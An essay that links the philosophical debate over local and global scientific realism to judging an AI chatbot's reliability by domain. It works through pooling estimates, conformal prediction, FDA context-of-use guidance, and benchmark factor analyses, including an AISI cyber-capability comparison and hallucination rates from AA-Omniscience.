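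Realists can make the same error while trying to be cautious. John Worrall argued in 1989 that we should believe only what our theories imply about the structure of the world, largely because physicists kept the equations of a few nineteenth-century theories after abandoning the entities those theories posited. Fitzpatrick objects that a few theories in physics don't show what we may believe in the rest of science. *Going local* (Asay 2019) defends localism about whole disciplines, which are still much larger units than single claims.

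A retail approach has to accept mixed results. In Magnus and Callender's example, one might believe in neutrinos but withhold belief about top quarks. They mention André Kukla's suggestion that science would be irrational if it were realist in some places and anti-realist in others, and reply that fitting one's opinions to the particular evidence is a model of rationality.

### How general the premises have to be

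The critics are right that every retail argument relies on more than the facts of its own case, as an example from Norton's earlier work on induction shows. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so probably all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, but it would be foolish to conclude that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, but only the first is good, because samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature, whereas "wax" is a name for many different substances.

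The premise about elements is general, since it covers gold and tin as well as bismuth. Someone tested it without first deciding whether science as a whole deserves belief. Perrin's premises were general in the same limited way. His argument depended on small visible grains following the same law as the molecules of a gas, and on his procedures not sharing a hidden error. Both premises apply beyond any single experiment, and other physicists could look for evidence against them.

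The framework that Duhem rejected is broader, since it applies to every science that posits unobservable things, and no experiment of Perrin's could have established it. But it adds only that evidence can in principle support claims about such things, which is close to Norton's general doctrine. It implies nothing about what share of current theories are true, so it isn't the premise that the no-miracles argument required but that could not be established. A physicist could accept the framework and everything Perrin assumed about grains and liquids, believe in molecules as a result, and still have no opinion about whether any current theory of quantum gravity is true.

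## Choosing how finely to divide an AI system's claims

Perrin's premises covered more than one experiment but much less than all of science. Someone deciding how far to trust an AI system likewise needs a mid-sized group of claims, large enough to have a track record and similar enough for that record to be evidence about the next one. Philosophers who agree that science as a whole is too large a unit still disagree about how small the unit should be.

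### Disciplines, theories and kinds of difficulty

In *Going local*, the philosopher Jamin Asay bases his localism mainly on the diversity of the sciences. Quarks, bacteria and beliefs all raise different questions. He compares the globalist to someone who lumps ethics and aesthetics together as "normativity" and then, because beauty is in the eye of the beholder, becomes an anti-realist about right and wrong as well. The sciences also differ in their methods. A geologist has to rely on surviving traces of the past, whereas an experimenter can create the phenomenon she wants to study, and it would be premature to assume that both kinds of evidence are equally good.

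Critics might say that localism collapses into globalism, because if the usual arguments for realism are good, they will succeed in discipline after discipline, and the localist will end up believing what the globalist believes. Asay replies that localism is a view about how to argue and doesn't dictate the conclusion. A localist who becomes a realist about every science has examined each one, and she might have concluded otherwise if some had developed differently. The globalist has assumed that success in astronomy and success in psychology have the same explanation. The same reply applies to AI. A hospital that tests a system in twelve domains and finds it reliable in all of them may end up with the same opinion as a hospital that relied on one overall score, but only the hospital that tested each domain would have noticed if the system were unreliable in one.

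Critics might also say that localism has no stopping point. If "science" is too broad a unit for debates about realism, "chemistry" may be too, then "organic chemistry", and so on down to single claims. Asay doesn't object in principle to dividing that finely. He thinks the unit should be as broad or narrow as is useful, and that at some point further divisions stop mattering, as they would if we debated the reality of even and odd numbers separately.

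Park (2019), in *Localism vs. Individualism for the Scientific Realism Debate*, thinks Asay's arguments support a smaller unit than the discipline. The caloric theory and the kinetic theory are both theories of heat, yet caloric and molecules are at least as different as fields and mitochondria. If such a difference means we shouldn't count the weakness of string theory against molecular biology, then we shouldn't count the failure of caloric against the kinetic theory either. Park therefore makes the single theory the unit, and calls this individualism. It follows from what he calls a basic rule for evaluating arguments, which is that we should decide whether to accept a claim by evaluating the argument for that claim, not the argument for a different one. He says philosophers of mind follow this rule, since they don't reject a recent theory of mind just because Descartes's argument for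 an older one was bad.

Park also points out a difficulty for anyone whose unit of evaluation can vary. When a localist evaluates a whole discipline, the failures of its past theories count against its present ones, but when she evaluates a single claim, such as that continents move, she is supposed to look only at the evidence for that claim. So whether a pessimistic induction is legitimate seems to depend on which unit she chooses, and the criterion "whatever is useful" doesn't settle that choice.

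In the master's thesis *How and Why to Localise the Scientific Realism Debate*, Elliott (2023) agrees that localists have left this gap. Biology differs from physics, but there are also differences within biology, so the localist has to explain why some differences matter and others don't. But Elliott rejects how Park uses the basic rule. As in the dispute over phlogiston and molecules, the failure of one theory can count against another if scientists reached both by the same method. Park can dispute that the methods were the same, but he can't dismiss this type of argument as a logical mistake.

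Elliott proposes judging methods instead of disciplines, and judging each method relative to a type of difficulty. The types include inaccessible or unfamiliar subject matter, conceptual difficulty, and subject matter that changes or reacts to the investigator. Elliott thinks the history of science can show whether a method is reliable for a given type of difficulty. We would still need detailed local evidence to establish which method and difficulty a particular theory involved.

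None of these philosophers is writing about AI, but their disagreement is useful for deciding when to trust it. Park's rule is good advice when the user has an argument for the claim itself, and the tenant follows it when she reads the ordinance. The rule helps less when she has only the chatbot's answer. The same system produced that answer and the earlier ones in much the same way, which meets Elliott's condition for treating a track record as relevant. So Park's rule gives her no reason to ignore the chatbot's track record.

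Elliott's types of difficulty also suggest that subject areas may be the wrong way to divide a chatbot's claims. A question might be hard because few texts mention the answer, because the answer takes many steps of calculation, or because the facts changed after the developer finished training the model. A tax question and a medical question that both depend on rules issued last month could have more in common than two tax questions do. People have to measure how much accuracy varies with subject or type of difficulty.

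### One claim, many groups

Suppose a chatbot cites a 2019 trial of an epilepsy drug in children. This is a citation, but it is also a claim about medicine, a drug, children and an event in 2019. The chatbot has a different track record in each of these categories, and the user has to decide which record to apply. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. Insurers face it when a customer both smokes and runs marathons.

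In the 1940s, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which we have reliable statistics. This is sensible, but a narrower group usually contains fewer checked cases, which makes its statistics less reliable. There may also be no single narrowest group. If the chatbot is right in 97% of its claims about drugs and 61% of its citations, neither figure is the right one for a citation about a drug. If such citations are a small part of both groups, nearly all of them could be right or nearly all could be wrong, so the user has to check some of them.

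A user can also cheat, perhaps without noticing, by grouping the claims after seeing which were right. Each time the chatbot makes a mistake, she can decide that the question was a special kind and that the chatbot still has no errors on the other kinds. Realists have had similar trouble saying which parts of a theory deserve belief. Asay quotes Matthias Egg's complaint that some of them have managed it "only with the benefit of hindsight".

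Juha Saatsi and Peter Vickers suggested a more defensible way to isolate a failure. Gustav Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction was false but made successful predictions, and they argued in 2011 that a realist should respond by showing that theorising in that field is unusual in a relevant way. Similarly, a chatbot user who suspects that questions about recent law are special can explain why, settle on a definition of that category, and then test it on claims that didn't prompt her suspicion.

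### From a field's success rate to its base rate

The choice of group matters in the base-rate dispute too. Magnus and Callender argued that nobody could know what share of theories are true without already having grounds for believing them. In 2018 Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann showed how to calculate a minimum for that share from how often theories in a field make successful predictions, which is easier to observe. Nyström (2025) explains and defends their argument in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*

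Dawid and Hartmann concede that Howson's objection defeats one version of the no-miracles argument, in which the realist picks a theory she already knows is successful and asks what could explain its success. That is like picking the winner of a lottery after the draw and asking how he could have won without cheating. If enough people bought tickets, somebody was likely to win. In the version they defend, the realist looks at all the theories scientists have tested in a field and uses the proportion that succeeded to estimate the chance that the next one will.

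As before, S stands for success and T for truth. The next theory's chance of success has two parts, since it may succeed and be true or succeed and be false:

P(S) = P(S given T) × P(T) + P(S given not-T) × P(not-T)

No probability is greater than 1, so the part for true theories can't be greater than P(T). If false theories succeed at a rate of at most k, the part for false theories can't be greater than k. P(S) is therefore at most P(T) + k, and rearranging gives:

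P(T) ≥ P(S) − k

The disease test shows that this works. Just under 5.1% of the people in that example tested positive, and healthy people tested positive 5% of the time. The difference is about 0.1%, or one person in 1,000, which was the true rate of illness. Someone who knew only those first two percentages could have worked out roughly how rare the disease was.

If 40% of the tested theories in a field succeed, and false theories succeed at most 5% of the time (k = 5%), then at least 35% of the field's theories are true. By Bayes's theorem, a theory that has succeeded then has at least a 92% chance of being true. Even a low success rate is enough if it is well above k. If 10% of theories succeed, which is twice k, a successful one is still slightly more likely to be true than false.

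This answers the charge of fallacy but leaves two practical problems. The first is counting the theories, which Magnus and Callender thought nobody could do fairly. Nyström replies that the realist doesn't need an exact figure, since a rough range may be enough, and that people who want more data can wait for scientists to test more theories. The second is justifying the value of k. An anti-realist who thinks that false theories often succeed will not grant that k is 5%, and Dawid and Hartmann say that the realist has to defend that assumption separately.

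Users of an AI system don't need this formula for claims they can check, but it might help when they can see only whether answers pass an easier test, such as staying the same in a fresh session. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers pass, and wrong answers pass at most half the time. Then at least 30% of the answers are right. This minimum is loose, since 60% are right if right answers always pass and wrong ones pass exactly half the time.

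But she can estimate k only from wrong answers she has already identified, and k may be different elsewhere. If the system learned a falsehood in training, it may repeat it in every session. For errors of that kind, k is close to 100%, and the formula no longer gives a useful minimum.

### Why success should carry over within a field

In *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, Boge (2018) questioned whether we can infer a new theory's prospects from a field's past success rate merely because the theory is about the same subject. As Nyström reports the argument, Boge imagines a group of fairly successful weather forecasters in ancient Greece. A new forecaster appears, and we know only that she also makes claims about the weather. We might reasonably doubt that she would do as well as the others until we learned whether she shared their methods or beliefs.

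The worry is stronger for novel predictions, the kind of success that realists care about. A novel prediction usually concerns a case where the new theory disagrees with its predecessors, so it is unclear why the predecessors' success should count in the new theory's favour. For example, Newton's mechanics and special relativity had both succeeded before physicists tested general relativity. But there were many rival theories of gravity at the time, and if success carried over within a field, physicists should have expected each of the rivals to succeed too.

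Nyström answers with a more detailed calculation. Suppose we think a field's overall success rate is either 20% or 80%, with equal probability. If we know only a new theory's field, we should treat the theory as a random pick from that field, with a 50% chance of success. If we then learn that an earlier theory in the field succeeded, we should give the 80% rate a probability of 80%, because a success is four times as likely at that rate as at the 20% rate. The new theory's chance of success rises to 68%. If the earlier theory had failed, it would have fallen to 32%. The earlier result matters because it changes our estimate of how often theories in the field succeed, even if the earlier theory's success neither causes nor implies the new one's.

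If we know something that makes it wrong to treat the new theory as a random pick, we should use that information. But Nyström insists that the sceptic has to produce it, and that it could favour the new theory. Later theories might, for instance, do better than earlier ones because science progresses. He thinks it could have been reasonable to have high hopes for each rival to general relativity before anyone tested it, even if those hopes turned out to be wrong. A run of failures would then have lowered the estimate for the next theory.

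In a second argument, Boge supposes that the theories in a field fall into five classes, and that theories from different classes contradict each other. At most one class can contain true theories, so Boge says that a theory's chance of being true can't be more than 20%. But if 60% of the theories succeed, and false ones succeed at most 5% of the time, Dawid and Hartmann's formula makes that chance at least 55%. Boge's main example is nuclear physics, where physicists use several models that make contradictory assumptions about how strongly the particles in a nucleus interact, and each model succeeds in its own area.

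Nyström accepts the arithmetic but rejects the 5% figure. If no more than a fifth of the theories are true and 60% succeed, false theories must succeed at least half the time. We can still expect theories in the field to succeed without taking their success as a sign of truth. The same could happen with software. If a chatbot gives a user five incompatible explanations of a bug in five sessions, and the fix based on each one passes her test, she has learned that the test is weak, not that the chatbot is usually right about the causes of bugs.

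Nyström's replies seem logically right. But we are rarely as ignorant as the calculation assumes, so Boge's question is still worth asking. A chatbot user usually knows something about her next question, perhaps that it concerns an obscure place or is unusually complicated, and this may make it unlike the ones she has checked. Unlike someone studying theories of gravity, though, she can make the assumption true. If she picks answers to check at random from all those the chatbot gives her in March, the record applies to all of them. It also applies to April's answers, as long as neither the chatbot nor the kind of question has changed.

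### What one average conceals

To see what can go wrong when the questions change, suppose a small company checks 1,000 of a chatbot's claims and finds that 900 are right.

| Domain | Claims checked | Right | Accuracy | Share of checks | Share of new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formulas | 700 | 679 | 97% | 70% | 10% |
| Employment law | 200 | 160 | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Local planning rules | 100 | 61 | 61% | 10% | 60% |

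The company then gives the chatbot to a department that deals mostly with buildings. The system is the same, and its accuracy within each domain is the same, but now only 10% of the questions are about spreadsheets, while 30% are about employment law and 60% about planning. To find the accuracy the department should expect, we multiply each domain's accuracy by its new share of the questions and add the results:

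(0.10 × 97%) + (0.30 × 80%) + (0.60 × 61%) = 70.3%

The chance of a wrong answer has roughly tripled, from 10% to 30%. The 90% was correct for the chatbot on the first set of questions, but anyone who applies it to a different set is treating it as a property of the chatbot alone. If the company had kept only the overall score, it couldn't have worked out the new figure.

The 70% is also less certain than one would expect from 1,000 checks. It depends mainly on planning, where the company made only 100 checks, and by the usual statistical formula it could easily be wrong by six percentage points either way. If the company had divided the 1,000 checks in proportion to the new questions, with 600 on planning, the margin would have been about three points. It makes sense to check most in the domains where one will rely on the system most, unless mistakes do much more harm in one domain than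 in another.

Dividing the record helped here only because the chatbot's accuracy differed between domains. If it had been right 90% of the time in all three, its expected accuracy would have been 90% for any mix of them, and dividing the record would have been as pointless as Asay's separate debates about even and odd numbers.

The same argument applies inside each domain. The 61% for planning might combine 85% for questions about permits with 40% for questions about boundaries. If the department asks mainly about boundaries, 70% is still too high. This seems to be a reason to keep dividing, and the only limit is how many claims the company can check.

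### The price of smaller groups

Suppose a user checks ten of a chatbot's claims about boundaries and all ten are right. Her best guess may be that it rarely makes mistakes on this topic, but ten claims are too few to rule out an error rate of 26% by the usual 95% standard. A chatbot with that error rate would get all ten right in about one of every twenty such trials, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. With 100 right answers in a row, she could rule out an error rate above about 3%. She would need about 300 to rule out one above 1%.

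After n checks without an error, the highest error rate that an evaluator can't rule out is about 3 ÷ n. Splitting a group in half doubles this limit for both halves. A company with 1,000 checks might want to distinguish ten domains, five claim types, and easy from hard questions. That makes 100 groups with ten checks each, and even a group with a perfect record could have an error rate as high as 26%.

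Small groups also produce differences that aren't real. Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time in all 100 of these groups. By chance alone, it will get ten answers out of ten right in about 35 groups, and seven or fewer right in about seven. A manager reading the results might declare 35 areas safe and ban the chatbot from seven others, although it is equally reliable in all 100. If she repeated the checks with new questions, most of the seven would look normal.

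So if a group is too big, its average hides differences that matter, and if it is too small, its average is mostly luck. The best size depends on how many claims the user can check and how much the system's accuracy really varies. The user can estimate both, so Asay's "as broad or as narrow as is useful" is less vague than it sounds, at least for AI.

### Letting a small group borrow from the whole

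She can combine a group's own record with the overall one, as statisticians often do in a technique called partial pooling. The estimate for a group starts at the overall average and moves towards the group's own record as the number of checks grows.

One simple method is to treat the overall record as a fixed number of extra checks. Suppose the overall accuracy is 90% and the user decides that it should count as 20 checks, which means 18 right answers out of 20. Her estimate for any group is then:

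(right answers in the group + 18) ÷ (checks in the group + 20)

If the chatbot got two out of five right in some group, its record there is 40%, but the estimate is 20 ÷ 25, or 80%, because five checks are too few to show that this group is very different from the rest. If it got 40 out of 100 right, its record is still 40%, but the estimate is 58 ÷ 120, or 48%, because the 100 checks far outweigh the 20 borrowed ones.

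Using 20 borrowed checks assumes that the groups' true accuracies mostly lie within six or seven percentage points of the average. The three domains in the company's example, at 97%, 80% and 61%, are much more spread out, so about four borrowed checks would suit them better. The estimate for two right out of five would then be 62%. A user with records from many groups can use the data to estimate how many checks to borrow instead of guessing.

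Partial pooling usually improves the estimates on average across groups, but it can make the estimate for an unusual group worse. If the chatbot is right only 40% of the time about boundaries, a user who checks five claims, finds two correct, and ends up with a pooled estimate of 80% is trusting it far too much. When a mistake would be serious, she should treat two out of five as a reason to check more claims before relying on either 40% or 80%.

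The method also depends on an answer to Boge's question. Borrowing from the overall record makes sense if, before looking at the results, the user had no reason to expect this group to be better or worse than the others. If she knows that the council rewrote its planning rules after the developer trained the model, she has such a reason, and she should borrow from other groups where the rules changed recently. Localism and globalism are then two ends of a scale, with localism giving the overall record no weight and judging each group on its own, and globalism giving it unlimited weight and reaching one verdict for the whole system.

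### What a guarantee can cover

Some statistical methods offer a guarantee, whereas the methods above offer only an estimate. One widely used method, conformal prediction, gives the user a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list will include the right one. Suppose a system suggests diagnoses and scores each possible diagnosis for implausibility. The user takes 99 past cases with known diagnoses and sorts the scores that the system gave to the correct ones. The 90th smallest score becomes her cut-off. For a new patient, she lists every diagnosis that scores no higher than the cut-off.

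If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being within the cut-off, which would put the correct diagnosis on the list. This holds however good or bad the system is, but a bad system produces longer lists.

But the guarantee is an average over all cases. A method that was right for 97% of the spreadsheet questions, 80% of the employment questions and 61% of the planning questions would satisfy a 90% guarantee for the company's original mix. The 90% figure would then overstate how reliable the method is for someone with a planning question.

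She would like a guarantee for her own question, but this is impossible without further assumptions. If we describe a question in enough detail, nobody has ever checked another exactly like it. Two systems could agree on every question anyone has checked and differ on hers, so we can't tell them apart by counting past results. To say anything about her question, we have to assume that the system's reliability is similar for similar questions, and then say what makes questions similar.

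*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, studies a compromise that gives up on single cases and asks for 90% reliability in every group that makes up at least 1% of the cases, without naming the groups in advance. A crude way to get this is to demand 99.9% reliability overall. Even if all the errors fell in one group containing 1% of the cases, the error rate in that group would be only 10%. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can do much better than this. Lists that include the right answer 99.9% of the time will often be too long to be useful.

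The user is in a better position if she names the groups beforehand. She can then calculate a separate cut-off for each domain, provided she has enough checked cases in each. These guarantees also hold when the mix of questions changes, as long as the system's reliability within each domain stays the same.

When the groups overlap, she can use multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, to calibrate the system's stated confidence within every group on a list, such as citations or drug claims. An algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level where the stated confidence doesn't match the results, corrects the confidence for those claims, and repeats until it finds no large mismatch. The list can be very long, but each group must contain enough checked claims.

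Gianluca Detommaso and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024. They formed some groups by clustering similar questions and others by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. This is close to Elliott's suggestion of sorting cases by difficulty rather than subject, but it must be possible to tell which group a case belongs to before knowing whether the answer is right.

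### How a drug regulator sets the unit

Regulators also have to choose a unit of assessment, and they can require companies to state it. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI models that drug companies use to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of their products. The FDA proposed to judge a model's credibility for a particular "context of use", meaning the model's role and scope in answering a specific question. Under this proposal, a model would have no general credibility that carried over from one use to another.

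A company would first state the question it wanted to answer and how the model would help answer it. It would then assess the risk, based on how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence and how bad a wrong decision would be. The amount of testing would depend on that risk. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone is used to decide which patients can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for monitoring. In another, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug, and the factory also tests a sample of vials independently. The model used to send patients home would need stronger evidence, because nothing else would catch its mistakes.

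A context of use is narrower than a domain in one respect. Two uses of the same model on the same subject can count as different contexts if people rely on the answers differently, even though accuracy alone wouldn't separate them. The FDA's approach therefore considers what will happen if the claim is wrong, which the philosophers and the statistical methods left out.

A general chatbot has no single context of use, because its users can ask it anything, but a user can define one. The buildings department might decide to use the chatbot only to find out which planning rules could apply to a site, with a member of staff reading each rule before anyone acts on it. It could then check 100 answers of that kind and count how often the chatbot missed a rule that mattered.

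## Testing whether reliability in one domain predicts reliability in another

Suppose the buildings department finds that 90 of the chatbot's 100 planning answers are right. A colleague then wants to ask the same chatbot about fire safety, where nobody has checked its answers, and wonders how much the planning record should count. Researchers have plenty of data on questions like hers, because developers and independent testers run most major AI models on the same benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks with known answers). If scores in some domains reliably predict the score in a domain that the tester leaves out, one verdict on the system may be enough, but if they predict nothing, every domain needs a separate verdict.

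### Ranking models and finding one model's errors

Most published evidence compares many models, but the colleague has only one chatbot. An invented example shows why this matters. Four models get 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of tax questions right, and 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of fire-safety questions. The correlation between the two domains is perfect, so someone who has seen the first three models' scores in both domains can predict the fourth's fire-safety score exactly from its 90% in tax.

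A user of the fourth model who knows only about the 90% and assumes it carries over will expect 90% in fire safety and get 60%. To predict more accurately, she would need to know how other models did on fire safety. Even if she correctly predicted 60%, she wouldn't know which four answers in ten were wrong. So one common factor could rank all the models perfectly even if they were all unreliable in the same areas.

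### How much of the variation one factor captures

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain this. His work led to factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations among many tests. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among test takers.

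If there are p benchmarks, all on a common scale, and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) ÷ p

If 12 benchmarks are unrelated, r is 0 and the share is 8%, which is one benchmark's worth. If r is 0.79, the share is 81%.

Real benchmarks are close to the second case. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026 and analysed the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve. (A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as how long it reasons before answering.) Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation.

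Other studies have found much the same. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), attributed 65.6% of the variation on 12 tests to a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than the agreement among Perrin's values of N, because the procedures aren't independent. The 75% and Zhu's 79.4% both come from data published by Artificial Analysis, the company that tests the models and runs the leaderboard.

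Researchers disagree more about how many further factors there are. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023). According to Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the largest of the three, comprehension, correlated at 0.51 with reasoning. Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu points out that the count depends on the rule for when to stop extracting factors as well as on the data.

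A general factor also depends on what the benchmarks cover. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative work in six domains and found that a single factor explained 81.5% of the variation in scores. The factor remained after the analysis controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If this is right, creative ability carries over from one kind of creative work to another and is not just reasoning ability, so a general factor drawn from science and coding benchmarks could miss it.

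### Newer models are better at nearly everything

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Within a single school year, the correlation nearly vanishes. Benchmark scores may correlate partly for a similar reason, since the models in these studies span years of rapid progress.

Zhu tested this by subtracting the part of each benchmark score that a model's release date predicts, and then repeating the factor analysis. The general factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the size of that fall is very uncertain and could be zero. It grew to about 24 percentage points when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. Release date is informative because newer models really are better, but it doesn't help someone choose between two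 models released this month. She needs to know how much the benchmarks still agree after release date is accounted for.

The same study comes closest to the test the colleague needs. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. The main results are for the four benchmarks that stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation between models on the missing benchmark. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the average predicted better when Zhu replaced linear methods with ones based on decision trees. Release date and model scale alone accounted for 46%.

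A figure of 77% is good, but it describes the whole range of models. The typical error was just under half a standard deviation, which is about seven points if the models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose a buyer considers only this season's models, whose scores have a standard deviation of eight points, and the typical error is still seven. The prediction then accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in those models' scores.

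The test was also easier than hers in one respect, because when Zhu left out one professional benchmark, the other three stayed in. Predicting performance on one set of office tasks from another is more like going from permits to boundaries than from planning to fire safety. Zhu notes that leaving out all four at once would be a stricter test, but didn't run it.

### Epoch's single score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, expresses the common factor as a number, its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Many models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch uses models tested on several to work out the benchmarks' relative difficulty. A model scores higher on the index if it does better on harder benchmarks.

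An index value means little by itself, so Epoch AI also fits a curve for each benchmark that converts the value into an expected score. On a benchmark with a steep curve, a small rise in the index means a large rise in the expected score. A user could therefore use the index, which compares models, to estimate her own chatbot's score on a maths benchmark, for example. But Epoch can fit a curve only if other models have been tested on that benchmark, so there is no curve for a subject like the fire regulations of a particular town.

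In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, based on how each benchmark ranks the models. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. Its summary gives a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, though its description of the analysis reverses the two figures. The gap is small either way, which is some evidence that dividing benchmarks by subject doesn't matter much for ranking models. Epoch warns that correlations are higher when the models span many years, which it says helps explain high correlations even on some benchmarks where current models differ.

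In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for only about half the variation, well below Zhu's 79%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two analyses used different benchmarks and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. A second component is borderline statistically significant. Models that score high on it are good at tasks that require acting over many steps, such as operating a computer, but worse at vision and advanced maths than their general capability would suggest. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

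Epoch uses this result to ask why one dimension explains so much, and describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they improve together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

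In a deep world, the colleague can treat a good record on planning as evidence about fire safety, but in a contingent world it is evidence only if the developer also worked on fire safety or something close to it. The model would then be fairly reliable on popular subjects, but could be much less reliable on obscure ones than its reputation suggests.

Epoch AI takes the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. It thinks the large sums developers spend on specialised training data may be better evidence. Even that isn't decisive, because training on one speciality might still help with others. The natural test would be to see whether scores on an unusual task follow the general dimension, but outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't tell which tasks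 are unusual for it.

### Good at one test, worse at another

Two comparisons from July 2026 show how uneven models can be within a single subject. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones at hacking. It describes two kinds of test. One consists of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a web page. The other requires a model to carry out an entire attack on a simulated network. The simulation that AISI describes in most detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

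On the narrow tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, but in the simulated network it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below a weaker Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, in the network. V4-Pro and Opus 4.5's similar results on the narrow tasks therefore did not predict similar results in the long attack on the network.

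AISI says it can't tell whether a model stalls because a particular step is beyond its hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. It also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. If the problem is long plans, a model's record on short questions may overstate its reliability on long tasks in every subject, and it would be better to divide the record by task length than by subject.

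AISI adds that it tested only cyber capabilities and that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". This is stricter than the factor studies suggest. If GLM-5.2 performs as well as Opus 4.6 at hacking, a high correlation between benchmarks is some reason to expect fairly similar performance in other areas. But the evidence for that expectation comes entirely from other people's data about other models. A reader who wants to draw the inference has to defend the correlation separately, and it may not hold here if open-weight developers put unusually high or low effort into hacking.

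### Knowing more and guessing less

Most benchmarks score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", though the two are very different for a user who can't check the answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave models 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. They gave the models no search or other tools and told them that declining to answer was better than answering wrongly.

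A model's score on their index is the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. They also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get fully right. The rest of those questions were answered partly right or not at all. The breakdown in this table is calculated from their published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
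|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% |

GPT-5 knew more than twice as many answers as Haiku. Yet when either gave a definite answer, the chance that it was right was about the same. Someone who had ranked the two by how much they know would have trusted GPT-5's answers far more, with almost no justification. (The percentages are low because the questions are meant to be ones that only an expert in the field could answer, and the models date from 2025, so nobody should read them as the accuracy of today's chatbots on everyday questions.)

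General capability didn't reliably predict this kind of restraint. Jackson and colleagues compared their index with Artificial Analysis's intelligence index and found that models such as MiniMax M2 did well on general capability but badly on factual reliability. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and generally weaker model, did the reverse. This is the clearest evidence here against reaching one verdict on everything a system says, because a model's general capability ranking can differ from its ranking on factual reliability, which is what matters to a user who can't check its answers.

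The most reliable model also varied by domain. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, while Grok 4 led both in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Domains averaged 1,000 questions each, so models a few points apart may be equally reliable. A change of leader is therefore weaker evidence of specialisation than Grok 4 Fast's nine-place rise.

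Even so, these results can't show that Claude 4.1 Opus knew more about law than about medicine. The question-writing process kept questions that were difficult for leading models, but that doesn't guarantee that the medical questions were exactly as hard as the legal ones. A lower score in medicine could mean weaker knowledge or harder questions. To compare a model's performance in two domains, we need a measure of difficulty that applies to both.

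### Predicting success from what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) built such a measure in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They define 18 scales for what a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven are for general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for knowledge of broad areas such as the natural sciences. The other two cover further sources of difficulty: how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above.

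Written rubrics describe every level of demand on each scale, and the language model GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings mostly agreed with those of five people who rated a sample. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and calculated each model's ability on each scale, which they define as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time.

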